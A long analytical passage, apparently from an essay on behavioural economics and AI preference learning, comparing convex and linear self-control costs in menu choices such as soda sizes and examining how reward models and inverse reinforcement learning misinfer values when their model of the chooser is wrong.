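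Reddinger's results don't clearly favour either explanation. The largest change came between a 20 and a 50 percent chance, while the estimates for a 50 percent chance and certainty were close. If certainty mattered, the largest change should have come between those last two. The drinker's r² would predict a steadier change, because doubling the chance doubles the cost relative to the gain. But the standard errors are too large to rule out either pattern, and the 20 and 50 percent groups also differed in what they were uncertain about.

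The two explanations may be compatible. Fudenberg and Levine argue that convex self-control costs can produce both the preference for certainty and its connection with delay. If they are right, evidence that people overvalue sure things would support convex costs too. Testing whether people who become more patient under risk also make compromise choices would help distinguish the explanations.

### How often people make compromise choices

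A researcher can observe a compromise choice directly only by offering the same person two options both with and without a more tempting third. Of the experiments described here, only the one on soft drinks clearly did this. The dictator game had a suitable menu, but Noor and Takeoka report only group results. The experiments on two-option menus, on preferences over menus and on risk had no more tempting third option.

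Even in the soft-drink experiment, the 28 percent who switched were a share of those who had chosen 32 ounces, not of all customers. On the students' imaginary trip, 9 percent of drink orders were for 32 ounces when the 44-ounce size was available. If 28 percent of those orders changed to 21 ounces when the 44-ounce size was removed, that would be about 2.5 percent of all drink orders.

The adults may have switched more often, but there is a rough upper limit. When the menu included a 12-ounce drink but not the 44-ounce one, 111 of the 304 adults chose 12 ounces and 102 chose 16, leaving 91 people, or 30 percent. Even if all 91 had chosen 32 ounces when the 44 was available, 28 percent of them would be only about 8 percent of the sample, and some of those would have switched without any change to the menu.

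So a linear learner would not have encountered the drinker's pattern in most of these customers, at least with this range of sizes. Its mistakes would be concentrated among people who buy large drinks, the customers a city would most want to understand before restricting the largest size.

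## Other causes of middle choices and how to tell them apart

Shoppers also move towards the middle when no option is tempting and they don't need self-control. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 business students to choose among products that were better on one feature but worse on another. For example, a calculator with more functions was also more likely to need repair. A model with 16 functions received 48 percent of choices when it was the middle one of three, but 26 percent when it was at the end of the range. For a model with 32 functions, the figures were 40 and 29 percent. Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points by being in the middle.

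Consumer researchers call the tendency to favor middle options the compromise effect. Simonson proposes that people who can't decide which feature matters more pick the option that is easiest to justify, and they can defend a middle option as offering some of each. The evidence for this is mixed. In a pilot with 147 students, the effect was stronger among those who expected to explain their choices to the class, but in the main study that expectation made almost no difference.

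The tendency to choose middle options is well established. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) pooled 142 experimental results and found that people pick middle options significantly more often than others, although the size of the effect depended heavily on study design. The effect tended to be weaker for goods that people use up, such as drinks, and stronger for practical products. If temptation were the main cause, we would expect the effect to be weaker for practical products.

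Shoppers may also learn about the products from the range on offer. A customer who doesn't know how big a medium cup is gets some idea from seeing a large one beside it. In Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008), people who are unsure which version of a product suits them, but know that their tastes are middling, sensibly take the middle one. Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured people's inferences about where the available products lay on a scale of price and quality. These inferences alone accounted for two-thirds of the average effect of changing the options.

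If the soda drinker is learning from the menu, a shop that hides the large cup deprives her of useful information. The rental firm's luxury car is ambiguous in the same way. Kamenica shows that a firm may offer an expensive product at a loss because of what customers infer from it. A regulator who sees that nobody rents the car can't tell from that alone whether the firm is using it to inform customers or to weaken their resistance.

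### Rival accounts of self-control

Other explanations also involve temptation but differ in how a person deals with it. A fixed stock of willpower, as explained earlier, leads to the same four purchases as the drinker's cost of r². A temptation that weakens self-control, the idea behind Noor and Takeoka's 2015 model, can also lead to them, though not with the drinker's utilities. Lipman and Pesendorfer give utilities for which it does.

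| Option | Commitment utility (u) | Temptation utility (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish | 10 | 0 |
| Small dessert | 5 | 2 |
| Large dessert | −4 | 4 |

In their example, the cost of resisting each unit of temptation equals the highest temptation utility on the menu. When the menu has only the healthy dish and the small dessert, that rate is 2. The healthy dish scores 10 and the small dessert scores 5 + 2 × 2 = 9, so the diner orders the healthy dish. Adding the large dessert raises the rate to 4. The healthy dish still scores 10, but the small dessert now scores 13 and the large one 12, so he orders the small dessert.

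A diner with these utilities and a convex cost of r² would order the same dishes from these two menus and from the other two pairs, but for a different reason. In Noor and Takeoka's model, a craving weakens his resolve. With convex costs, his resolve is unchanged, but the healthy dish now requires him to resist more.

Borah and Garg propose a quite different rule to explain the switches at both ends of the soft-drink range. Their chooser first strikes out one or more of the options she ranks worst, so she doesn't feel that she has given in completely, and then takes the most tempting of the rest. How many she strikes out depends on the best and worst options on the menu. Offered 16, 21 and 32 ounces, she might strike out the 32 and buy the 21. If the shop adds a 44-ounce cup, the 32 looks less bad, so she might strike out only the 44 and buy the 32. If it adds a 12-ounce cup instead, the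 21 looks worse, so she might strike out both the 21 and the 32 and buy the 16.

With only two options, this chooser always strikes out the worse one and takes the better. The drinker can't be following the rule, because she buys the large when the only alternative is the small. But a customer who bought the small from that pair could still have convex costs. In the variant where the large has a temptation utility of 4, the drinker would buy the small.

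### Tests that change the menu

If a customer simply likes the medium best, she will keep buying it after the large is removed from the menu. If she switches to the small, the large was affecting her choice, unless she switches just as often when the menu stays the same.

Adding a very small cup helps separate self-control costs from a dislike of extremes. Suppose the cup has a commitment utility of 14 and a temptation utility of 0. On the full menu, choosing it would mean facing a temptation gap of 5, so the drinker won't buy it. Because it is the least tempting drink, it leaves every other gap unchanged, so she still buys the medium. But someone who avoids extremes might switch to the small, which is no longer at the end of the range. Someone following Borah and Garg's rule might also switch to the small, because the new cup raises her standards.

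Borah and Garg prove that adding an option to the menu, tempting or not, never moves a person with convex self-control costs to a better one of the existing options. If she was passing over a better option, it must have been less tempting than the one she chose, and a new temptation never makes the less tempting of two options relatively easier to choose. The result also holds when willpower is a fixed stock and when temptation weakens self-control.

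Temptation would produce a one-sided compromise effect, but the general effect occurs at both ends of the range. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) describes how a new option at either end tends to help the neighbour that it turns into a middle option. In 2011, Lipman and Pesendorfer knew of no evidence for or against a one-sided version.

A shop can also tell these causes apart without stocking a new cup, by dropping the small from the full menu. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume, as an axiom of their willpower model, that removing a better option the person didn't choose leaves her choice unchanged. The same is true with convex costs. She would have chosen the better option if it had also been more tempting, so it can't have been the one she was struggling to resist. But a customer who avoids extremes might move up to the large, because the medium is now the smallest cup.

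The shop could also leave the large on the menu board and mark it as sold out. Simonson did something similar with students choosing between an apartment 11 miles away and one 6 miles away in worse condition. Half chose the apartment 6 miles away. The share was 66 percent when the list also showed an unavailable apartment 1 mile away in even worse condition. Turning down a drink nobody can buy takes no self-control, so a customer who still moves to the medium is probably avoiding extremes or learning from the range of sizes. The test isn't perfect, because seeing a large soda might still set off a craving.

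All of these tests depend on which option is the most tempting. On menus that share a most tempting option, a person with convex costs obeys WARP, because each option's net value stays the same. People with a fixed stock of willpower, or with cravings that depend on the most tempting option, obey it too. If a shop always sells the large and a customer's choices among the other sizes still reverse, none of these three accounts can fully explain her behaviour.

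The next table shows what different customers, who all buy the medium from the full menu, might buy after a change to the menu. It leaves out Noor and Takeoka's craving model because, with the drinker's utilities, that model can't produce a choice of the medium from the full menu.

| Why she buys the medium | Large removed | Very small cup added | Only small and large on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it best | Medium | Medium | Either |
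| Avoids extremes | Small or medium | Small or medium | Either |
| Learns from the range | Small or medium | Small or medium | Either |
| Convex cost of r² | Small | Medium | Large |
| Willpower stock of 3 | Small | Medium | Large |
| Strikes out the worst | Small | Medium or smaller | Small |

### Tests that use lotteries and advance choices

A lottery can distinguish convex costs from a craving. Suppose the drinker can buy the small, the large, or a coin toss between them. The coin toss has a commitment utility of 7.5 and a temptation utility of 3. Its gap is 2, so its net value is 7.5 − 4 = 3.5, compared with −3 for the small and 2 for the large. She takes the coin toss because she can resist part of the temptation at much less than half the cost of choosing the small.

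If a craving were the cause, the large would set a single rate of self-control cost for everything on the menu. The coin toss would then be worth exactly the average of the other two options, so it could never beat both. Noor and Takeoka mention this difference between their models, using the example of a person who is indifferent between two options and is then offered mixtures of them. The test doesn't rule out limited willpower, since a person with a willpower stock of 3 would also take the coin toss.

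One well-known experimental result favours the craving model. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. This doesn't change the temptation gap between the options, so a person with convex costs should decide the same way both times. In the craving model, the second pair is less tempting overall, which lowers the rate and makes it easier to choose the chance of $5 million. But Noor and Takeoka acknowledge that Fudenberg and Levine can derive the same behaviour from convex costs if people are also tempted to spend all their winnings immediately.

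The shop can tell convex costs from limited willpower by asking the drinker in advance how much she would gain if it removed the large from a menu of medium and large. She will buy the medium either way, so her answer measures only the cost of resisting the large. Her answer is 4 if resisting costs r², and zero if she instead has a willpower stock of 3.

But an answer of zero would be hard to interpret, because a convex cost can produce the same choices as a fixed stock of willpower when there are only a few options. In Masatlioglu and colleagues' construction, the cost rises very slowly up to the willpower limit and very steeply after it. For the drinker, a cost of 0.1 per unit up to a gap of 3 and 20 per unit beyond it would produce all four of her purchases. Removing the large from the pair would then be worth 0.2 to her, which she might well report as zero.

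A positive answer doesn't rule out a limit either. Borah and Garg also discuss a model by Meng-Yu Liang, Simon Grant and Sung-Lin Hsieh, in which resistance has a linear cost up to a limit and is impossible beyond it. With a cost of 1 per unit and a limit of 3, the drinker would again make the same four purchases, and removing the large from the pair would be worth 2. So her answer measures the cost of resisting a gap of 2, but gives little information about larger gaps.

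More options would help distinguish a convex cost from a fixed stock of willpower, as in the earlier example with four. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that if the options are varied enough, any nonlinear convex cost will lead to some choices of that kind, which a fixed stock can't produce.

### A learner that allows for convex costs

The simplest repair is to let each option's score depend on the most tempting option on the menu. The drinker's learner would need one set of scores for menus that include the large, with the medium first, the large second and the small last, and another for the menu of small and medium, with the small first. These scores fit all four purchases, whether her costs are convex or her willpower is limited.

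This learner works only if we know which option tempts her most on each menu, and it needs more data. With five sizes, a single set of scores has four differences to estimate, while separate sets have ten. It also can't predict what she would do if the shop added an extra-large, because it has no scores for menus that include one. Its scores still aren't her values, since the first set ranks the small last. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* makes a similar point about models that adjust for the compromise effect. They can capture middle choices whatever the cause, so accurate predictions don't show that a model has the right explanation.

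A more ambitious repair is to estimate the shape of the cost along with the utilities:

P(x from A) ∝ exp( β [ u(x) − κ( max over y in A of v(y) − v(x) )^γ ] ).

The formula gives the linear learner when γ = 1 and convex costs when γ is above 1. It can also approximate limited willpower. Setting κ to w^(−γ) makes the cost (r/w)^γ. As γ grows, this cost approaches zero for gaps smaller than w and grows without limit for larger ones.

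A learner that correctly assumes convex self-control costs learns the most from the purchases that a linear learner misreads. Suppose its only data are that a shopper buys the small when the menu has small and medium, and buys the medium once the large is added.

The large must be the most tempting of the three, because otherwise the two menus would have the same most tempting option and she would obey WARP. The medium must be more tempting than the small, because adding a temptation can only move her to a more tempting option. She must rank the small above the medium, because she chose it from the first menu even though it was less tempting. If she also buys the medium when the only alternative is the large, she must rank the medium above the large. The learner then has both her rankings, which a linear learner could never get from purchases alone.

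Even with her true utilities, the learner still can't determine the shape of the self-control cost. Her four purchases show only that the cost is below 5 at a gap of 2 and above 11 at a gap of 4. Doubling the gap therefore multiplies the cost by more than 2.2, so the exponent γ is above about 1.14, but it could be 2 or 20.

To find γ, the learner needs to know her self-control cost of resisting at least two different gaps. Suppose the shop adds a cup between the medium and the large, with a commitment utility of 4.5 and a temptation utility of 4, and asks her in advance how much she values various menus.

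| Menu | Value of the menu | Value of the smaller drink alone | Self-control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, in-between | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| In-between, large | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Medium, large | 3 | 7 | 4 |

She expects to buy the smaller drink each time. The first two costs are equal, so the two gaps are equal too, and together they make up the gap between the medium and the large. Doubling the gap multiplies the cost by four, so γ is 2. If her costs were linear, the last cost would be 2. This calculation doesn't require her temptation utilities, but it does require her answers on a common scale, such as how much she would pay to swap one menu for another.

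The learner also has to assume that the cost depends only on the gap in temptation. The craving model could explain the same three costs if the gap between the in-between cup and the medium were three times the gap between the in-between cup and the large, and the rate were three times as high when the large was on sale. To rule this out, the learner would need ratings of how tempting each drink is, or a test like the coin toss.

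### Mistaking a taste for a weakness

A learner that assumes convex costs can make the opposite mistake from a linear learner. Suppose another customer, Carl, isn't tempted by soda. He wants a mid-sized drink but doesn't know how big the cups are. When the shop sells only small and medium, he assumes the medium is too big and buys the small. When he sees the large, he realises the medium is what he wants. The medium is worth 8 to him and the small 6.

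Carl buys the same drinks from these two menus as the drinker does, so the learner concludes that Carl ranks the small above the medium and finds the larger sizes hard to resist. If a delivery app hides the large to help him, he goes back to the small and is 2 units worse off. Because the learner predicted this switch, the app's records would seem to confirm its mistaken conclusion, whereas the shop's sales figures exposed the linear learner's mistake.

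A learner can also misread people who prefer the medium, especially if it sees only choices from the full menu. With a cost of r² and the drinker's temptation utilities, someone would choose the medium over the small even if she ranked the small up to 12 units higher, so her purchase would look the same as that of someone who likes the medium best. If the designer assumed that everyone would rather drink less, the learner could keep treating the medium as a lapse for a person whose favourite it was, however often she bought it.

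Even a clear reversal doesn't show that a person wants help sticking to a choice. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by the economist Marco Casari, in which people chose between $100 sooner and $110 later. When both dates moved, 65 percent reversed their choice. Casari then offered those who had reversed a way to commit to the later payment. Only 61.5 percent took it when it was free, and 17.9 percent when it cost $2.

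An app could make a similar offer by asking customers, before they see the menu, whether to hide the largest size. The drinker would accept, because the menu is worth 9 to her without the large and only 3 with it. Carl would have no reason to accept, and neither would someone who simply likes the medium. But a customer who overestimates her self-control might also decline, so a refusal is weaker evidence of what she values than an acceptance is.

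## What studies of preference-learning systems show about wrong models of the chooser

No study appears to have trained a linear learner on the choices of real or simulated people whose self-control costs are convex. The research on contracts by Masatlioglu and colleagues comes closest, but the firm in their model already knows how its customers choose. We therefore have to judge how much the drinker's case matters in practice by analogy with learners that make other mistakes about people.

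### Learning values and biases together

A learner that treats lapses as random noise can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about her values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They address the problem by inferring the person's bias along with her values.

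In one study, researchers simulated a person walking through a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. She divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so the donuts become more attractive as she gets close to them. She doesn't foresee this if she is naive, but if she is sophisticated she may take a longer route to avoid passing the store. The learner starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and biases, and infers which combinations best explain her route.

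In one test, the chooser went to the donut store twice and to the cafe once, taking the longer route to the cafe. A learner that allowed for temptation gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the cafe. A learner that ignored temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and their guesses are a weak standard for judging a learner anyway.

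This learner was given every restaurant on the map, so it had the whole menu, but it could not have explained the drinker's choice. Each restaurant gives utility I on arrival and utility D one step later. When the person is about to choose, she picks the option with the highest I + D/(1 + k). Multiplying by 1 + k gives (I + D) + kI, which is the choice score u + κv, where u is total utility, v is immediate utility and κ is k. For a single choice, this is therefore a linear learner. Its advantage comes from the detours, which show that she would rather not face the donuts and so work like advance rankings of menus.

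*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this study and several later ones assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. Dropping that assumption wouldn't help with the drinker, who always makes the same choice from the same menu.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm from a person's irrationality with the harm from a wrong model of it. They simulated choosers with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and noise. They had set the choosers' values themselves, so they could check the learner's inferences against those values.

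A learner that treated a biased chooser as merely noisy could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored her choices and kept its initial guess. With the right model, it could learn more from seven of the eight kinds of irrationality than from perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, for example, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whichever of four sets of values they had, so the learner found out almost nothing about their values. Short-sighted drivers with some of those values left the road to overtake, which gave the learner about half the information it needed to tell the four sets apart. The drinker's compromise choice similarly misleads a learner that assumes linear costs but reveals how she ranks the drinks to one that allows for convex costs.

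Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model was often good enough. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed noise. A roughly correct model would also be enough for the drinker. A learner that took her self-control cost to be 1.5 times r to the power 1.5, instead of r², would put it at about 4.2 for a gap of 2 and 12 for a gap of 4. With her true utilities, it would still predict all four purchases correctly.

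These simulations don't show how much harm it does to assume a linear self-control cost. In a one-off choice, none of the eight kinds of irrationality makes an option's appeal depend on what else is available. The randomly generated environments also offered only two options per decision, so there was no middle option to choose.

### Why behaviour alone does not separate values from biases

It is hard for a learner to identify the right kind of bias from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which contains her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. They show that even if the learner knows what she would do in every situation, which for the drinker means all four menus, any reward function fits her behaviour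 when paired with a suitable planner.

The drinker's purchases fit her true commitment utilities with a self-control cost of r². They also fit a planner that always maximises reward, if the reward is 1 for buying the medium from the full menu, 1 for buying the small when the alternative is the medium, and so on for her other purchases. They also fit someone who ranks the large best and the small worst but systematically acts against her own interests.

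Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out the stranger explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, a reward function that just restates the chooser's behaviour is among the simplest, and reversing both the values and the planner adds very little length. They call part of this argument semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language. If they are right, a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a person's values, and it can't get those assumptions from observation.

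The learners in earlier sections assumed that a drink has the same commitment utility whatever else is on sale, and that the drinker's advance rankings of single drinks reveal that utility. Someone could reject the second assumption and say that she is too strict with herself in the morning and undervalues an afternoon soda, and no number of purchases would settle that disagreement.

### When the learner has the wrong menu

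A learner can also misjudge what a person was able to choose. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes flashy packaging.

One study simulated people choosing routes across a grid with patches of lava, and gave a robot the wrong list of routes the person could have taken. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is how much worse it did than it would have with the right list.

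| Routes on the robot's list | Where the best route appeared | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Both lists | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Both lists | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Robot's list only | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Robot's list only | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list often made no difference. A few cases of very high regret account for the high average in the last row. In the worst of these, the person took the best route open to her, but it was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she wanted the opposite of what she actually wanted.

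If the drinker has a willpower stock of 3 instead of a cost of r², her case fits this table. When the large is available, she doesn't have enough willpower to choose the small, so she is choosing between the medium and the large. A learner that thinks she could have chosen any of the three fits the fourth row. It correctly infers that she ranks the medium above the large, but wrongly infers that she ranks the medium above the small.

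Suppose the shop's records leave out any drink that nobody bought. If nobody bought the large, the learner treats her purchase as a choice between the small and the medium, which is the case in the last row. She took the worse of the two, so the learner learns only the mistaken ranking. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the assumed list of options too long rather than too short. A shop could do this by recording everything on sale, although that wouldn't correct the mistake about the small.

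### Whether small mistakes stay small

Since no model of a person will be perfect, it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferences about that person's values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues report a discouraging result for cases where people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any record of behaviour, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values are very far from those the learner infers. They construct this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions in the record, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

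The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The divergence is between the person's choice probabilities and those the model would predict given her true values. The result holds if the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward as the values change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once raising a value makes an option less likely to be chosen, raising it further can't make that option more likely again.

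In Hong and colleagues' simulations of short-sighted choosers and choosers who misunderstood their surroundings, the error in the inferred values shrank as the error in the learner's model shrank. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards the way people really played, its estimate of the players' goal improved.

The drinker's example shows the same steady improvement. Suppose the learner is given only purchases from the full menu, her true temptation utilities, and the correct values for the small and the large, and can fit any κ. With a linear cost, it must overrate the medium by at least 0.5. Raising the cost exponent from 1 to 1.05 reduces this minimum error to 0.31, and raising it to 1.1 reduces it to 0.13. Above about 1.14, the error can be zero, even though the true exponent is 2.

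The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for someone as consistent as the drinker. If only the medium's value is unknown and choices follow a logit, c is at most β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she buys the medium. As p approaches zero or one, c approaches zero and the bound on the error becomes too loose to be useful.

### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes are harmless to a learner that assumes the logit. Their theorem guarantees that the learner will identify the best action in every situation as long as the person takes each action at least occasionally and the best one most often. To rank all possible behaviours correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β, the amount of noise.

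To test whether the drinker meets the condition for identifying the best action, we treat each menu as a situation and suppose that she occasionally slips. She fails because the small is best on two of the four menus, but she usually buys something else from them. A person with linear costs who usually gives in to temptation would also fail, so the failure doesn't depend on convexity. That is a reason to use a linear learner, which allows for temptation, instead of treating choice scores as values.

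*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives more general conditions that we can apply to the linear learner. The two that matter most here are that the person must never behave in a way that is impossible under the learner's model, and that whenever the model matches her behaviour, the values the learner infers must be close to her true ones.

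Suppose that the large is always on sale and that the drinker's choices follow a logit based on her net values, which are −3 for the small, 3 for the medium and 2 for the large. With enough data, the learner can work out these net values, up to a constant and the scale set by β. It then adds back the self-control cost its linear model assigns to resisting the large. If κ is 2, it adds 8 for the small and 4 for the medium, and infers commitment utilities of 5, 7 and 2. These utilities fit her choices perfectly, but the small's is 8 units too low, which places it below the medium. The learner would rank the small first only if κ were above 3.

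The error for each drink is the difference between the assumed and the true self-control cost, so it does not depend on how much she values the drinks. Skalse and Abate require a learner to be close for every set of values the person might have. If her commitment utilities were nearly equal, even a small error could reverse their order.

When the large option is sometimes unavailable, the learner also violates the other condition, because no linear cost can produce the chooser's switch between the small and medium options. Skalse and Abate note that some algorithms may handle data that are impossible under their assumed model. The earlier logit learner reached an answer, but it ranked the medium option first.

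Skalse and Abate's general conclusion is much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues'. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, including the logit, a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a large error in the inferred values. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure error. Someone who values two drinks at 13 and 13.01 behaves almost exactly like someone who values them at 13.01 and 13. Hong and colleagues would call the difference between these people tiny, but Skalse and Abate would call it large, because their measure ignores scale and the two people rank the drinks in opposite orders. Confusing these two people would do little harm to either, but the drinker's case is more serious because her commitment utilities for the small and the medium differ by 6.

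*MAVRL* (2026), which combines several types of feedback, also tests learners that make faulty assumptions about people. It varies how noisy people's comparisons, demonstrations and ratings are, and how readily they stop a system. The tests don't include people whose choices depend on the options they turn down.

### What comparisons of two answers can show

People who compare a chatbot's answers two at a time can't make a compromise choice, but their choices from different pairs can form a cycle, as the drinker's do. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses a test that also detects subtler inconsistencies. The test uses each pair's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities of being chosen. If each option has a single score, the log-odds around any loop of options add up to zero.

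If the drinker's choices follow a logit model based on her net values, the log-odds are 2β for small over medium, β for medium over large and 5β for large over small, which add up to 8β. Her commitment utilities cancel in this sum, leaving β[φ(4) − 2φ(2)], where the bracketed term is the extra cost of resisting one gap of 4 instead of two gaps of 2. This extra cost is zero if φ is linear and positive if φ is convex.

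The test can therefore detect convexity even when her most frequent choices form no cycle. In the earlier variant where the large has a temptation utility of 4, her usual choices from pairs fit a single ranking, but the log-odds around the loop are 2β, 4β and −2β, which sum to 4β.

Xing applied a version of this test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistencies around loops made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where each model had a single score. The difference is statistically significant but small. By the same measure, the drinker's figure would be 71 percent.

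The votes don't show that anyone was struggling with temptation. Xing's explanation is that people notice some differences between answers more easily than others, although the votes can't confirm it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* suggests another cause, which is that different qualities may decide different comparisons. It is also possible that no individual voter was inconsistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes Condorcet's paradox, in which three people with consistent but different rankings produce a cycle when they vote by majority. It also proves that a reward model can agree with every majority only if there is no such cycle.

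Even a learner trained on every pair equally often can go badly wrong when it fits one score per option to such data. Xing gives an example in which most people choose the better answer in every pair, but the fitted scores still put the second-best answer first. The noisy drinker is a worse case. She chooses the large over the small more reliably than she chooses in either of the other pairs, so the large wins the most comparisons overall. A logit learner therefore gives the highest score to the drink she ranks worst, and if her choices are noisy enough, it reverses her whole ranking.

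Some newer models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each answer several numbers instead of one score and calculates a separate preference for each pair. It could fit the drinker's three choices from pairs, but a system using it would still need a rule for deciding what to give her. One approach, called Nash learning, treats the decision as a game in which two players each propose an answer and try to win the comparison. Each of the drinker's options beats one other and loses to one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Without noise, the solution is therefore to give her each drink, including the large, a third of the time, regardless of what she would choose from the full menu.

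### What happens with more than two answers

Larger menus can reveal a compromise choice, but a learner that still assumes the logit model may learn less from them than from pairs. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on questions with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, where a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers. The reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher when each question came with one answer of each type, but it could score GPT-3.5's higher when each question came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

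Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the informative style and choose evenly among the three answers that have it. Each of those answers gets about 23 percent of the choices, and the short one gets 30 percent. The logit therefore gives the short answer the highest score. Nobody's preference between the two styles has changed, so this isn't a compromise choice. A designer who added options to look for compromise choices would first need to rule out that similar answers were splitting the choices.

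*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests more directly whether a third answer changes a language-model judge's preference between two others. The judge ranks answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. The test counts a reversal if A ranks above B in one list and below it in the other. Because the judge ranks all three answers together, a compromise effect could appear. But the test counts reversals in either direction and doesn't establish which answer is the most tempting, so a high count wouldn't be evidence of convex costs.

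Language models' own choices also seem to depend on the menu. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested these choices against six conditions from economic theory, and they satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives least well. This could matter when developers use a language model's judgements in place of people's, because a learner that assumes the logit model would misread those judgements too. This result isn't evidence that language models have anything like self-control costs.

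*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people did not notice when researchers secretly swapped their stated preferences. Reward models trained on the unstable labels looked no different on standard measures of performance. The drinker's choices are perfectly stable, unlike the preferences in these experiments, but in both cases a developer who relied on the usual measures could miss the mistake.

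### Recommenders and the missing experiment

A recommender can learn about compromise choices more easily than a chatbot's reward model can, because it selects what appears on the screen and can record the whole menu. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues designed for tempted viewers doesn't use this advantage, because it assumes linear self-control costs.

A researcher could use Chan and colleagues' method to measure the errors caused by assuming linear self-control costs. The researcher would simulate viewers with known values, gradually raise their cost exponent from 1, and have a learner that makes this assumption infer their values from what they watched. Each menu would need at least three items, with the most tempting one available only some of the time. The results would show how curved the cost has to be, and how often the menu has to change, before the learner starts recommending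 the wrong things.
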